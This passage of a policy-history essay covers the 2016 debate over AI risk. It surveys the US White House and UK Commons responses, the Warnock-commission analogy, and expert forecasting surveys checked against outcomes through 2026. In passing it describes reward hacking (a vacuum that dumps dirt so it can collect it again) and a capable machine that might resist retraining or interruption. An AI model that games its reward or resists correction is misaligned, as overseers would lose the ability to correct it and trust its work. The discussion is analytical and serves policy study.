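Ryan Hagemann of the Niskanen Center, another Washington think tank, wrote to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy that officials who speculate about catastrophe "invite reckless and counterproductive regulation", whatever the original warning asked for. He wanted them to avoid doomsday scenarios altogether and to intervene only when harm became realistic. He agreed with the people he was criticising about research, and approvingly quoted the Future of Life Institute's view that the best course was to support AI safety research and leave the growth of the technology alone.

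Hagemann gave no example of a project that fear had stopped, though one would have strengthened his argument. He mainly disputed the burden of proof. He thought officials should set aside a danger nobody had quantified, while Wilson thought reasonable grounds for concern were enough to justify action. Hagemann's rule would make governments act late on unprecedented dangers, because nobody can calculate their odds, while Wilson's would sometimes stop harmless work. Someone who expects mistakes with AI to be reversible will prefer Hagemann's rule.

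The Chamber of Commerce, which represents more than three million businesses, thought existing laws and regulators already covered AI's privacy, security and safety problems. It opposed any broad law and wanted specialised agencies to lead on standards, alongside best practices supported by industry. In *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, the Mercatus Center, a free-market research group at George Mason University, asked for "permissionless innovation", which lets developers try new things without first asking an authority. These groups had an interest in light regulation, but the Chamber also asked the government to support basic research into safety and bias, which almost no one opposed by 2016.

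### Attention as a scarce resource

The German philosopher Alfred Nordmann held that ethical concern is a scarce resource, which people should not waste on unlikely futures. He had developed this view in writing about nanotechnology, where he noticed that writers tended to ask what would follow if a technology became possible, and a few lines later ask what society should do about it, as though it had already arrived. Good's argument about the ultraintelligent machine can move in the same way from "if somebody built one" to the need to prepare.

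Nordmann was right that this happens, but people also plan for floods by reasoning about what would follow if the river rose. Unlike those who worry about general AI, flood planners have records of past cases. His objection therefore amounts to a claim that general AI is unlikely, and Sotala and Yampolskiy denied that anyone could know that.

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett called worrying about general AI an "imprudent pastime" because it distracted people from more immediate threats. The threat he described in a 2015 essay for the website Edge was that people would hand control of their affairs to machines that cannot think. This fear overlaps with that of the institutes, because Sotala and Yampolskiy also warned of a gradual handover like the one that had alarmed Joy, although they were worried about clever machines.

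Ng wrote that fears of killer AI were causing leaders to "misallocate resources to address a phantom", but he did not say which resources. He wanted leaders to worry about jobs instead. According to the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), he told an audience at Stanford that people were using the hype about evil AI to whitewash the loss of jobs. The Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants were nearly all private money, and some of them paid for research on AI's economic effects. The White House concluded in October 2016 that fears of superintelligence should have little effect on current policy.

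In 2025 the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi published survey experiments that partly tested whether worry about existential risk from AI crowds out worry about present harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments involved more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. Those who read about existential risk became more concerned about it, but no less concerned about present harms. Ordinary readers therefore seem able to hold both worries, but the experiments did not cover legislatures' timetables or foundations' budgets, which have firmer limits.

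### Harms that had already happened

Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in *The New York Times* in June 2016 that the fear of superintelligence drew attention away from discrimination that engineers were already building into ordinary AI systems. The loudest voices in the debate, she wrote, belonged to affluent white men, who might well face no more immediate threat from AI. Google's photo software had labelled black people as gorillas. The news organisation ProPublica had just examined a program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. Among those who did not reoffend, the program had wrongly rated about 45 per cent of black defendants as higher risk, compared with about 23 per cent of white defendants.

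Several submissions to the White House that summer raised the same concern. DataKind, a charity that lends data scientists to good causes, quoted Crawford's line that AI "will reflect the values of its creators", and warned that designers could hide behind a machine's apparent impartiality. The Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, a coalition of more than 200 organisations, pointed out that systems trained on historical data learn from a history full of discrimination. The consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton complained that "hysteria" about killer robots was drowning out more legitimate ethical concerns, citing the court software as one such concern.

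Booz Allen also feared that the hysteria would derail research useful to the economy and the armed forces. Crawford was impatient with talk of superintelligence too, but for different reasons. Unlike the think tanks, which wanted officials to worry less about AI, she wanted them to worry more, but about other problems with it.

Some replies to Crawford denied that anyone had to choose between research on bias and research on safety. Google told the White House that it applauded both research on bias and the work in "Concrete Problems", and AAAI asked for both. The two subjects overlap technically. A court program learns from records of who was arrested, because nobody has a complete record of who committed crimes. If the police arrest black people more readily for the same offence, the program will predict who gets arrested rather than who commits crimes. Russell's vacuum cleaner has the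 same defect. It is rewarded for collecting dirt rather than for keeping the floor clean, so it dumps dirt in order to collect it again.

Despite the overlap, a funder with one grant to award would still have had to choose between work on court software and work on superintelligence, and more research would not have settled the choice. Someone could accept everything Bostrom claimed about the future and still put the defendants first, because they exist and the harm to them is certain, or accept all of Crawford's evidence and still put extinction first, because so many more lives depend on it.

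Even groups that acknowledged bias disagreed about how to address it. The Leadership Conference thought independent review might be necessary to ensure a system was fair. The Software & Information Industry Association thought requiring audits of every statistical model would be too broad. It pointed to credit scores that accurately predict insurance claims but do the most harm to already disadvantaged groups. Some American states had banned insurers from using them, while the federal regulator had studied them and taken no action.

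## How the United States and British governments answered in 2016

On 12 October 2016 the White House and a House of Commons committee each published a report on AI. Both had taken evidence from many of the same groups, including the Oxford institute and the AAAI, and both thought it too early for broad new laws. The White House also made the unusual argument that a government should do nearly the same things now whether or not fears about superintelligence were justified, so it did not have to decide who was right.

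### Workshops and a request for advice

On 3 May 2016 the Obama administration announced a subcommittee of officials to coordinate federal work on AI. Six weeks later the subcommittee ordered a plan for federally funded research, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *The National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan*.

The administration also held public workshops. MIRI counted four, while insideHPC's *White House Releases Report on the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gives five. The extra one was probably a session at an entrepreneurship summit in California, which was not part of the original series.

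*The White House Considers the Future of AI* (Conn, 2016) describes the first two workshops. Oren Etzioni, who ran an AI research institute in Seattle, opened the workshop on law and governance by arguing that there was ample time to deal with general AI later, so people should concentrate on jobs and privacy. In reply to an audience member, he added that software would behave unexpectedly more often as it became more complex. At the workshop on AI for social good, Stephen Smith described traffic lights that anticipate traffic instead of reacting to it. An early version had not accounted for pedestrians, a small example, without superintelligence, of Yudkowsky's warning that leaving out one thing people value could spoil everything else.

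The workshop on safety and control took place in Pittsburgh on 28 June. Participants often discussed how engineers can list the situations a system will meet in a laboratory but not in the open world. They wanted AI developers to learn from people who build aircraft, bridges and power stations, who are used to making the case that a design is safe before anyone depends on it.

Both the institutes and their critics answered the White House's request for information. Soares wrote for MIRI, and his colleague Andrew Critch sent a separate response. Critch wanted universities to train AI researchers to think more like computer security experts, who spend much of their time trying to break into their own systems. He thought machine learning researchers had less of this habit because in their field it is often faster to build something and see what happens, and he did not want anyone to develop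 a superintelligent machine that way.

Bostrom submitted four "shovel ready" topics on behalf of the Future of Humanity Institute: oversight, reward hacking, interruption and value learning. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also covered the first two, and the institute had already worked with DeepMind on interruption. Value learning included learning from people who are not perfectly rational. For example, if a man pays for a gym every month but never goes, a machine that learns his preferences by watching him has to work out whether the payments or the absences are the mistake.

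None of the four topics would have required a law or restricted a company. Ian Goodfellow of OpenAI also asked for public money, so that researchers could start on the problem early instead of reacting to serious failures. Manuel Beltran, the respondent from the aerospace company Boeing, had a more radical doubt. He thought nobody should impede narrow AI, but that general AI had "dubious benefits and ominous consequences", and he wanted long-term work on the ethics of pursuing it.

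### The report and the research plan

The White House's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* made 23 recommendations, many of them about present uses of AI such as driverless cars, air traffic control and decisions about individuals. The report concluded from the public's responses that broad regulation of AI research or practice was "inadvisable at this time". It favored adapting existing rules where AI changed the risks, with agencies bringing in senior technical experts to help. Ryan Calo had wanted a new federal commission to supply that kind of expertise.

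On safety, US officials asked AI researchers and safety engineers to work together towards a mature field of AI safety engineering, which is close to what the AAAI had requested. The subcommittee would watch for milestones on the way to general AI and report to senior officials. The US officials also asked companies to keep the government informed of their progress, but did not seek the power to require this.

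The Computing Community Consortium (2016), an American group that promotes computing research, observed that the research plan "received less press". The plan's first strategy was long-term investment in AI research that would keep the United States a world leader. The fourth was to make AI systems safe and secure, and it included a short passage on long-term safety that resembled the institutes' own work. Officials wrote that software might eventually improve itself by making large changes to its own code. They called for research on systems that check whether they still follow their designers' goals, on confining systems during evaluation, on value learning, and on values that would provably survive self-modification. A few years earlier, hardly anyone outside the institutes and their circle had worked on these questions.

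The plan set objectives but provided no budget, so each agency had to pursue them with its own money. The federal government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015, but neither document reserved any funding for long-term safety. Researchers could now tell funding agencies that the subject was a national priority, but the agencies could still fund other work. The Trump administration's 2019 update kept all seven of the plan's strategies.

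On 20 December 2016 the White House published a follow-up report on how AI would affect jobs and growth, *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy*, but it published no follow-up on general AI.

### Almost exactly the same policies?

The officials concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent general AI "should have little impact on current policy". They gave three reasons, which MIRI quotes. First, they thought general AI was at least decades away. Second, the best way to prepare for it was to address existing, less extreme risks, such as poor security, while investing in some research on longer-term dangers. Third, they argued that in the near to medium term, a government that shared these concerns would adopt "almost exactly the same policies" as one that did not.

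This was a clever way to end the argument because those who agreed with Andrew Ng and those who agreed with Bostrom could support the same budget. The White House also offered roughly what the best-known advocates of caution wanted. Soares, for example, wanted research and no broad regulation. But the officials overstated the strength of all three reasons.

They attributed the claim that general AI was at least decades away to a consensus of private-sector experts. But they also cited a survey in which half of the AI researchers thought human-level AI at least 50 per cent likely by 2040. That was 24 years away, and the researchers' estimates left a real chance that it would come sooner. In the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute said the average expert saw about a 10 per cent chance of it arriving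 in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists. Even so, the surveys did not justify planning as if general AI could not arrive for decades.

The second reason, that present problems are good practice for later ones, is partly right. Kay Firth-Butterfield, an ethics adviser to the AI company Lucid, gave Conn the example of explaining a program's decisions. Citizens need such explanations when a government uses AI to make decisions about them, and the same methods might help people understand a much more capable system. But engineers usually learn to prevent accidents from earlier accidents. Stephen Muggleton, representing the AAAI, told members of Parliament that engineers needed to be able to find exactly where a learning system had failed and then retrain it. That works for a driverless car, which does not resist retraining, but it may not work for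 a machine that does, or for one whose first serious failure is a catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt accepted that it is normally too early to study the safety of a technology nobody has built, because the research gets easier as the technology gets closer. He thought general AI deserved an exception because it might transform society so completely. The White House supported long-term research, which implied some agreement with him, but it did not say how much research the exception justified.

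The claim that both governments would choose the same policies is the most doubtful of the three. Funding to make AI more capable speeds up progress, which is welcome if the fears are unfounded. But if they are justified and safety research is behind, faster progress leaves less time to catch up. This is the reasoning behind differential technological development. The research plan called for more work on both capability and safety but did not address which would advance faster.

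Officials have to take a view on whether the fears about advanced AI are justified, a question the White House said they could leave open, because the answer can change which research they should fund. In an example with invented numbers, they can spend a sum on making AI more capable or on making it safe. If the fears are unfounded, capability research is worth 10 points and safety research 4. If the fears are justified, capability research does 20 points of harm and safety research is worth 30. If officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that the fears are justified, they should choose capability, which is worth 8.5 points on average against 5.3 for safety. At 20 per cent, they should choose safety, which is worth 9.2 points on average against 4 for capability.

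A worried government would also have wanted the legal power to find out what companies were building, and a plan for what to do when the subcommittee reported that a milestone had passed. The White House recommended watching for milestones but did not say what officials should do if one was reached. Neither measure would have been much of a burden if the fears turned out to be wrong. That made both acceptable even to a sceptical government and so, by the officials' own reasoning, good candidates for adoption.

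The argument is stronger on regulation. In 2016 nobody could have written a sensible licensing test for general AI, not even a government that believed every word of *Superintelligence*. A worried government and an unworried one probably would have regulated alike for a while, though the worried one would have had more reason to start working on a test.

### Obama's benchmarks and Hibbard's reply

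Barack Obama told the magazine *Wired* that October that general AI was still "a reasonably long way away" and that he had told his national security team to worry more about nearer threats. One of his examples was a narrow program that had been ordered to obtain nuclear launch codes and was very good at its job. He saw "some prudence" in looking for benchmarks that would show general intelligence was approaching. If people could see it coming over three or five decades, he said, later generations would "figure it out". He also joked that somebody should stay close to the power cord, a safeguard Good had considered and rejected in 1970.

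Obama's approach works only if the benchmarks appear early enough for people to develop safeguards. If a reliable safety method takes 20 years to develop and the benchmarks appear five years before general AI does, people who wait for the benchmarks before starting will finish 15 years late. In 2016 nobody knew how long the safety work would take or how much warning the benchmarks would give. The administration whose officials were supposed to watch for them also had three months left in office.

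Bill Hibbard, who had long wanted international regulation of general AI, thought the White House had badly underestimated AI's impact. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), he objected to the report's remark that many people compared the promise of AI to advances in mobile computing. He compared it instead to the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and were trying not to alarm the public, but he gave no evidence.

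He worried more about the people who would own intelligent machines than about a machine escaping its owners. He argued that human brains are all roughly equal in intelligence, but artificial ones would vary as much as buildings and ships do. If people's wealth came to depend on the intelligence they could afford, the rich would buy larger artificial brains and use them to get richer. Eventually ordinary people would not understand the language the most intelligent brains used to discuss policy, so they would have no part in the discussion.

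Hibbard wanted the public to have a right to know the purpose and workings of every advanced AI system. He pointed out that even respectable companies hide misconduct in secret software, as Volkswagen had done to cheat emissions tests. The White House had recommended transparency only for AI systems that state and local governments bought with federal money, which would have left out nearly everything large technology companies were building. Hibbard recognised that openness would also help people who wanted to build something harmful, so he proposed that governments search for powerful AI systems as they already do for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons.

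Hibbard's proposal had the same problems as Joy's inspections, and publishing how every system worked would have been reckless if any of them were as dangerous as a weapon. A confidential report to the government would have avoided that risk. But Hibbard had at least named a policy that would depend on what AI resembled. If AI really resembled mobile computing, governments would not need to look for it as they look for nuclear weapons.

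### The Commons inquiry

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee started its inquiry in March 2016, after the government failed to produce a short statement of the evidence behind its policy on AI. The committee received 67 written submissions, heard 12 witnesses and visited DeepMind in London.

At the first hearing, on 24 May, Nick Jennings of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning said that general AI was an extremely long way off. Members brought up the films *Terminator*, *Demolition Man* and the latest *Captain America*. When the chair, Nicola Blackwood, asked Cotton-Barratt what legislators should do immediately, he told her to write rules for current technology that would still work if the technology improved radically, rather than look for final answers to the long-term questions. For example, a rule that a doctor must check each of a program's recommendations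 works well if the program makes ten a day, but if a later version makes ten thousand, the doctor will end up approving them without reading them.

The Future of Humanity Institute, the Cambridge centre, the Future of Life Institute and the Global Priorities Project (an Oxford policy group) sent a joint submission. They thought a "Warnock-style" commission would make the best use of Britain's expertise. Jennings also recommended the Warnock model. He contrasted it with the handling of genetically modified crops, where he thought nobody had engaged the public early enough.

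### What Warnock did

In 1978 doctors in England delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), the fertilisation of an egg outside the body. Four years later the government asked the philosopher Mary Warnock to chair an inquiry into the ethics of IVF and of research on embryos. Its members included doctors, lawyers, a biologist and a theologian. They disagreed about the moral status of an embryo, and some opposed research altogether. But in 1984 a majority recommended allowing scientists to study an embryo for up to 14 days, under licence, and making it a crime to study one for longer. Parliament passed a law on these lines in 1990, and an authority that licenses clinics and laboratories began work in 1991.

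In a January 2026 debate, a member of the House of Lords again cited Warnock's committee as a precedent for superintelligence, because it had helped to set a standard for IVF "long before the scientific developments made it possible" (Parallel Parliament, 2026). This is wrong about IVF, since the committee first met after the first IVF baby was born, but it better describes the 14-day limit on keeping human embryos alive in a laboratory. Nobody came close to that limit until 2016, so the committee had set it some three decades before anyone could break it. People worried about general AI wanted governments to set limits in advance in the same way.

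The 14-day limit on embryo research has lasted partly because it is easy to check. It falls just before the embryo develops the first trace of a body axis, but inspectors only have to count the days. AI had no such measure, so a law that allowed research "up to human level" would have left laboratories arguing about where that level was. IVF is also easier for one country to regulate, because an embryo in a foreign laboratory does no harm to people in Britain, while a dangerous AI built abroad might. A Warnock-style commission on AI could have brought different kinds of people together and given the public a say, but it might not have found a line as clear as the 14-day limit.

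### Two more proposals and a warning

Nesta, a British foundation that promotes innovation, had made a different proposal in February 2016. Its chief executive, Geoff Mulgan, complained that it was "no-one's job to work out what needs to be done", and called for a Machine Intelligence Commission with powers like those of the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution. The Royal Commission had investigated and advised for about 40 years before the government closed it in 2011. It could not make rules, but ministers sometimes acted quickly on its advice, as when it recommended unleaded petrol in 1983. Nesta's model suited AI better than Warnock's committee in one way, because the committee had disbanded after reporting, while a permanent body could revise its advice as the technology changed.

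Businesses wanted some rules, but most feared rules that came too early or fitted badly. The trade association techUK warned that too much regulation at that stage could stifle innovation and lose Britain its lead, though it considered a framework for legal and ethical questions "vital". Rob Buckingham, who ran a robotics centre at the UK Atomic Energy Authority, feared "too much red tape" at the wrong time and wanted tests first and rules later. Mike Wilson of ABB Robotics, a maker of industrial robots, complained that standards were falling behind the technology, and the government's innovation agency reported that companies were asking for clear rules to plan around.

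### A standing commission, and the government's answer

The committee agreed that it was too soon for rules covering the whole field. It recommended a permanent Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science. Its members, drawn from law, philosophy, engineering, companies, campaign groups and the public, would develop principles for AI and advise the government on any regulation needed to set "limits to its progression". With that phrase, the committee came closer than the White House to considering restrictions on AI development. It did not say what the limits might be, and most of its discussion of ethics concerned verification, bias, privacy and liability.

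In December 2016 a member of Parliament asked whether the British government would assess how far the White House's recommendations applied to Britain. In a reply printed in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the government did not offer an assessment. It pointed to work on machine learning and data governance by the Royal Society and the British Academy, and said that recommendations would follow in 2017.

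The British government formally responded to the committee on 16 January 2017 and did not set up the commission. According to the Royal Society (2017), the co-chairs of the two academies' project welcomed the government's "signal that it will draw on expertise" to find the best principles and regulation. The academies had already been reviewing data governance when the committee reported, so ministers could say that the matter was under review. But data governance mainly concerns who may use which information for what purpose. A review of it would cover a hospital's records and might never address how to control a general AI.

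By mid-2018 the British government had announced three new bodies: a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, an Office for Artificial Intelligence and an AI Council (WiredGov, *Government's response to the Lords Select Committee AI report*, 2018). The centre came closest to what the Commons committee had wanted, although it was a government body and not part of the Turing Institute. In November 2023, seven years after the committee's report, Britain set up an institute to test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.

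### Where influence can be traced

MIRI called the White House's report "very promising", with some reason. The report described the intelligence explosion fairly, discussed "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" and cited a paper on AI predictions that MIRI had published, but none of this committed the government to anything. The Commons committee also mentioned "Concrete Problems" and DeepMind's work on an off switch, but made no recommendation about either.

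The institutes cannot claim much credit for the general support for safety research. The AAAI, Google and OpenAI had also backed it, and the White House would probably have endorsed it without hearing from MIRI. The research plan's passage on long-term safety is better evidence of the institutes' influence. It covers research on values that survive self-modification, which came from the institutes and a few people close to them, so their ideas had clearly reached the officials who wrote the plan. The ideas may have arrived through the submissions, the Future of Life Institute's research agenda or a conversation at a workshop.

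In Britain, the committee cited the joint submission and Nesta's paper shortly before recommending a commission, which suggests that both had some effect. But the committee had already recommended a Council of Data Ethics in an earlier inquiry, so it hardly needed outsiders to suggest a new body. It also went further than the institute's own witness, Cotton-Barratt, who had told it that the data council might be "the right level of foundation" for the time being.

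| What people asked for | United States | Britain | Can influence be shown? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research on making advanced AI safe | Adopted as a priority, with no money reserved for long-term safety | The committee described the need but made no recommendation | Only for the plan's passage on long-term safety |
| Work on the "Concrete Problems" | Cited as open problems | Cited by the committee | Shows that officials and members knew of the work |
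| A public commission on AI | Not adopted; a subcommittee of officials monitored progress | The committee recommended one; the government did not create it | Likely for the committee's recommendation, but not certain |
| No broad regulation yet | Adopted | The committee agreed, and the government proposed no general AI law | No, because too many groups asked for it |
| A public right to know about all advanced AI | Not adopted; limited to some publicly funded systems | Not recommended | No |
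| Superintelligence as a reason to change current policy | Declined | No recommendation | No |

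## How the forecasts of the time compare with what happened

American officials relied on expert opinion when they wrote in October 2016 that general AI was at least decades away. Researchers had surveyed experts three times since 2012, and the answers depended a good deal on whom they asked and how they worded the question. Ten years later, a few of the forecasts can be checked, but the main one cannot yet be.

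### The 170 replies behind the White House's figure

Müller and Bostrom sent a questionnaire to 549 people in 2012 and 2013 and reported the results in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). They asked by what year there would be a 10, 50 or 90 per cent chance that a machine existed that could "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", assuming that nothing badly disrupted science. The 170 people who replied (31 per cent) gave median answers of 2022, 2040 and 2075. The White House later quoted the 2040 figure.

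The respondents were not a representative sample of the field. Two thirds had attended events that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted. Of these, 72 had gone to conferences in Oxford on general AI, which only a small minority of researchers were then pursuing directly, and 43 had gone to a conference on the philosophy of AI. The rest were 29 of the 100 most cited authors in AI and 26 members of a Greek professional association, about a tenth of its membership.

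The groups differed more about consequences than about dates. The most cited authors expected an even chance by 2050, only ten years later than the Oxford group. But they put the chance that superintelligence would follow within 30 years at 50 per cent, compared with the Oxford group's 90 per cent. On average, they gave an 8 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe, while the Oxford group gave 24 per cent.

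Some sceptics refused to take part. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI for decades, called the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". If many other sceptics stayed silent for the same reason, the median dates are too early. To check, Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied. They got three more answers, which showed no sign of this bias but were far too few to rule it out. They also left anyone who ticked "never" out of the averages. Only seven people ticked it for the 50 per cent date, but 28 did for the 90 per cent date, so the 90 per cent figure of 2075 is probably somewhat early for the group as a whole.

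### Etzioni's poll and two ways to read it

Oren Etzioni, who ran the AI institute in Seattle, wanted to hear from people with a longer record in the field. In March 2016 the AAAI sent his one-question survey to 193 of its fellows, researchers it honours for sustained contributions. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* (2019) reports that 80 of them (41 per cent) answered. The survey gave Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, followed by the question "When do you think we will achieve Superintelligence?" Nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5 per cent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 per cent chose more than 25 years, and 25 per cent chose "never".

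Etzioni published the results in *MIT Technology Review* that September, with a subtitle claiming that few of the people who should really know believed AI was a threat to humanity. He treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon, so by his reading 92.5 per cent of the fellows saw no foreseeable threat.

The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell objected that Etzioni had not asked anyone about a threat. Russell, one of the best-known people warning about the danger, had himself ticked "more than 25 years" in the poll. He and Dafoe pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that the same figures would support a headline saying that 75 per cent of experts thought superintelligent AI was inevitable.

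They also argued that the two polls agreed, and the arithmetic supports this. The most cited authors in Bostrom's poll gave human-level machines an even chance of arriving by 2050, 34 years after Etzioni's poll, and superintelligence only an even chance of arriving in the 30 years after that. Anyone who held those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in Etzioni's poll.

Etzioni's conclusion followed from the fellows' answers only if people can safely ignore a danger more than 25 years away. Dafoe and Russell replied that nobody reasons this way about climate change. Two advocates of safety research had already rejected the assumption in the World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014). They expected human-level machines later than most AI scientists did, but they thought the safety work would take several decades.

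The form of the question hid the most important disagreement. A fellow who sees a 30 per cent chance of superintelligence within 25 years and one who sees no chance would tick the same box, because both think it will probably take longer. Yet the first has good reason to start preparing, and the second may not.

Dafoe and Russell offered thin evidence in return. They wrote that more than half of the most cited authors who replied to Bostrom saw at least a 15 per cent chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome. But only 29 replied, so "more than half" may mean 15 people, and a bad outcome can fall well short of extinction.

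Etzioni replied in November. He apologised for having quoted an anonymous fellow who likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and wrote of the remaining differences that "time will tell". The AAAI told the White House that most AI researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but three quarters of the fellows who answered Etzioni's poll expected it eventually, so much of their scepticism was about when it would arrive.

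### A change of wording worth 77 years

The largest of the three surveys was *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017). Katja Grace, who had won one of the Future of Life Institute's grants to study AI forecasting, and four colleagues invited all 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. They left the subject out of the invitation so that people with strong views would be no more likely than others to accept. In May and June 2016, 352 researchers (21 per cent) replied. They differed little from a sample of non-respondents in seniority, citations, gender or country, though their opinions may have differed.

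Grace and her colleagues asked about a more demanding milestone than Bostrom had, the point at which unaided machines could "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The combined forecast was a 10 per cent chance of this within 9 years and an even chance within 45 years, or by 2061.

Some of the researchers answered a second version of the question, which asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. An occupation consists of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. But the researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every occupation by 2138, 122 years away.

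Smaller changes in the wording of questions also affected the answers. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) reports that researchers asked for the year by which machines would have an even chance of doing every task gave a median answer of 40 years away. Others were asked for the probability of this happening within 40 years, and their median answer was 30 per cent. Respondents with first degrees from Asian universities put the even chance 30 years away, while those with first degrees from North American universities put it 74 years away. More than half of those asked nonetheless thought they disagreed "not much" with the typical AI researcher about the date.

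| Survey | Replies | Event | Date for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–13 | 170 of 549 (31%) | Machines can do most professions as well as a typical person | 2040 |
| Etzioni, March 2016 | 80 of 193 (41%) | Machines are much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field | None given; 7.5% of the fellows expected it within 25 years |
| Grace and colleagues, 2016 | 352 of 1,634 (21%) | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 |
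| Grace and colleagues, 2016, second wording | Some of the same 352 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 2138 |

If a change of wording can move the date by 77 years, most researchers probably had no settled forecast. A government could have used these results to reject confident predictions of any particular decade, but not to set a schedule.

The median researcher surveyed gave a 5 per cent chance that the long-run outcome of advanced AI would be extremely bad, "e.g., human extinction". Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give more priority to research on reducing the risks, and only 12 per cent wanted less. Most of them thought such AI was decades away, so their answers are good evidence against Etzioni's assumption that researchers who gave distant dates were unconcerned.

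### Forecasts that have come due

The researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues also forecast narrower abilities, giving AI an even chance of translating languages as well as people by 2024, writing high-school essays by 2026 and driving a truck by 2027. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by the end of 2022, more than three years early. Trucks began carrying freight without drivers on a few American routes in 2025, but that is much less than a truck driver's whole job. Even if the researchers had judged the odds perfectly, about half of these events would have come early and half late, so one or two results are weak evidence of their skill.

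Bostrom's respondents gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level machines by 2022, and Grace's gave the same chance by 2025. No machine had met either survey's definition by those dates, but an event with a one in ten chance usually doesn't happen, so this does not count against the forecasts.

In the letter that opens the White House report, the American officials called it "very unlikely" that machines would match the breadth of human intelligence within 20 years. That period ends in 2036, so nobody can yet say they were wrong. But they had little reason to be sure, since a large review of technology forecasts that they cited had found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips.

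### The signs that researchers told officials to watch for

The officials described a "broad chasm" between narrow and general AI, and wrote that decades of attempts to cross it by broadening narrow systems had made little progress. They had asked researchers how a government could tell that general AI was getting closer. The researchers suggested three kinds of signs: success at broader and less structured tasks, a single method that does what used to take several, and solutions to particular technical problems, especially transfer learning, in which a system uses what it learned from one task to learn others faster.

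One milestone was for a single method to cover a larger range of uses that had previously needed several, and it has clearly been met. In 2016 engineers generally built separate systems to translate text, label photographs and answer questions. The officials thought it infeasible to turn any one of these systems into a general one, because each needed special methods. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a neural network design that they first used for translation. Engineers have since trained such networks on enormous collections of text and images, and a single model can now translate, write programs, describe a photograph and solve mathematical problems. The best systems still combine several techniques. They learn first by predicting text and then by trial and error, and they hand some work to ordinary software such as search engines.

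The forecast about transfer of learning was largely met. The officials imagined a model that learned to translate English into Spanish and could then quickly learn to translate Chinese into French or write Russian poetry. Part of this happened within weeks. In November 2016 Google described a system that was trained to translate between Japanese and English and between Korean and English, and could then translate directly between Japanese and Korean. Today's chatbots can do everything in the officials' example without further training.

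AI models have read a great deal of Chinese, French and Russian, so it is hard to know how much of their skill in those languages is transferred and how much is practised. An unfamiliar task is a better test. The games in ARC-AGI-3, a test released in March 2026, come without instructions, so players have to work out the rules. People can solve all of them. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, put the best AI score at 0.5 per cent in March. In September, the foundation's "OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3" reported that the model scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent with features that OpenAI had designed to help it manage what it had seen. Models have therefore improved very quickly at unfamiliar tasks, but how well they do still depends on the software around them.

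**The forecast that AI would handle broader and less structured tasks has partly come true.** On a computer, one system can now do an unusually wide range of work. But the researchers' example was a housecleaning robot that could do all the routine jobs in a home as well as a person. In 2025 robots could tidy some rooms they had never seen, but they were slow and made mistakes, and no company has publicly shown one that matches a person at all routine housework. This is probably partly because it is harder to give a robot large amounts of practice at physical tasks than to train a program on large amounts of text.

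The gap between narrow and general AI therefore looks much smaller than it did in 2016, largely because researchers broadened methods that began with narrow tasks, the approach that the officials thought had failed. Nobody knows how far off general AI still is once a milestone has passed, because the researchers who suggested these milestones disagreed about which path led to it and had never seen it achieved.

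### Task lengths and dates in 2026

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, tries to measure progress by timing skilled people on a set of tasks and finding the length of task that a model completes half of the time. In "Time Horizon 1.1" (January 2026), METR put this length at about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, and about three and a half hours for GPT-5, released in August 2025. In March 2026 it corrected its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20 per cent. By May, in "Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models", it put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer.

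The model fails at half of the sixteen-hour tasks, so it cannot replace an employee for two working days. Most of the tasks also involve software and have a clear goal, so that METR can tell whether the model succeeded. Much of an office job consists of finding out what a client wants or noticing that a plan has stopped making sense, and a model may improve more slowly at that. The trend is strong evidence that AI is getting better at well-defined work on computers. Using it to predict a date for general AI also requires assuming that the trend will continue and that AI will improve similarly at the rest of human work.

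Experts have predicted earlier dates since 2016, though not within the next few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers that closely followed Grace's 2016 survey. The researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task by 2047, 14 years earlier than the 2016 survey's date. As in 2016, they gave a far later date, 2116, when asked about occupations.

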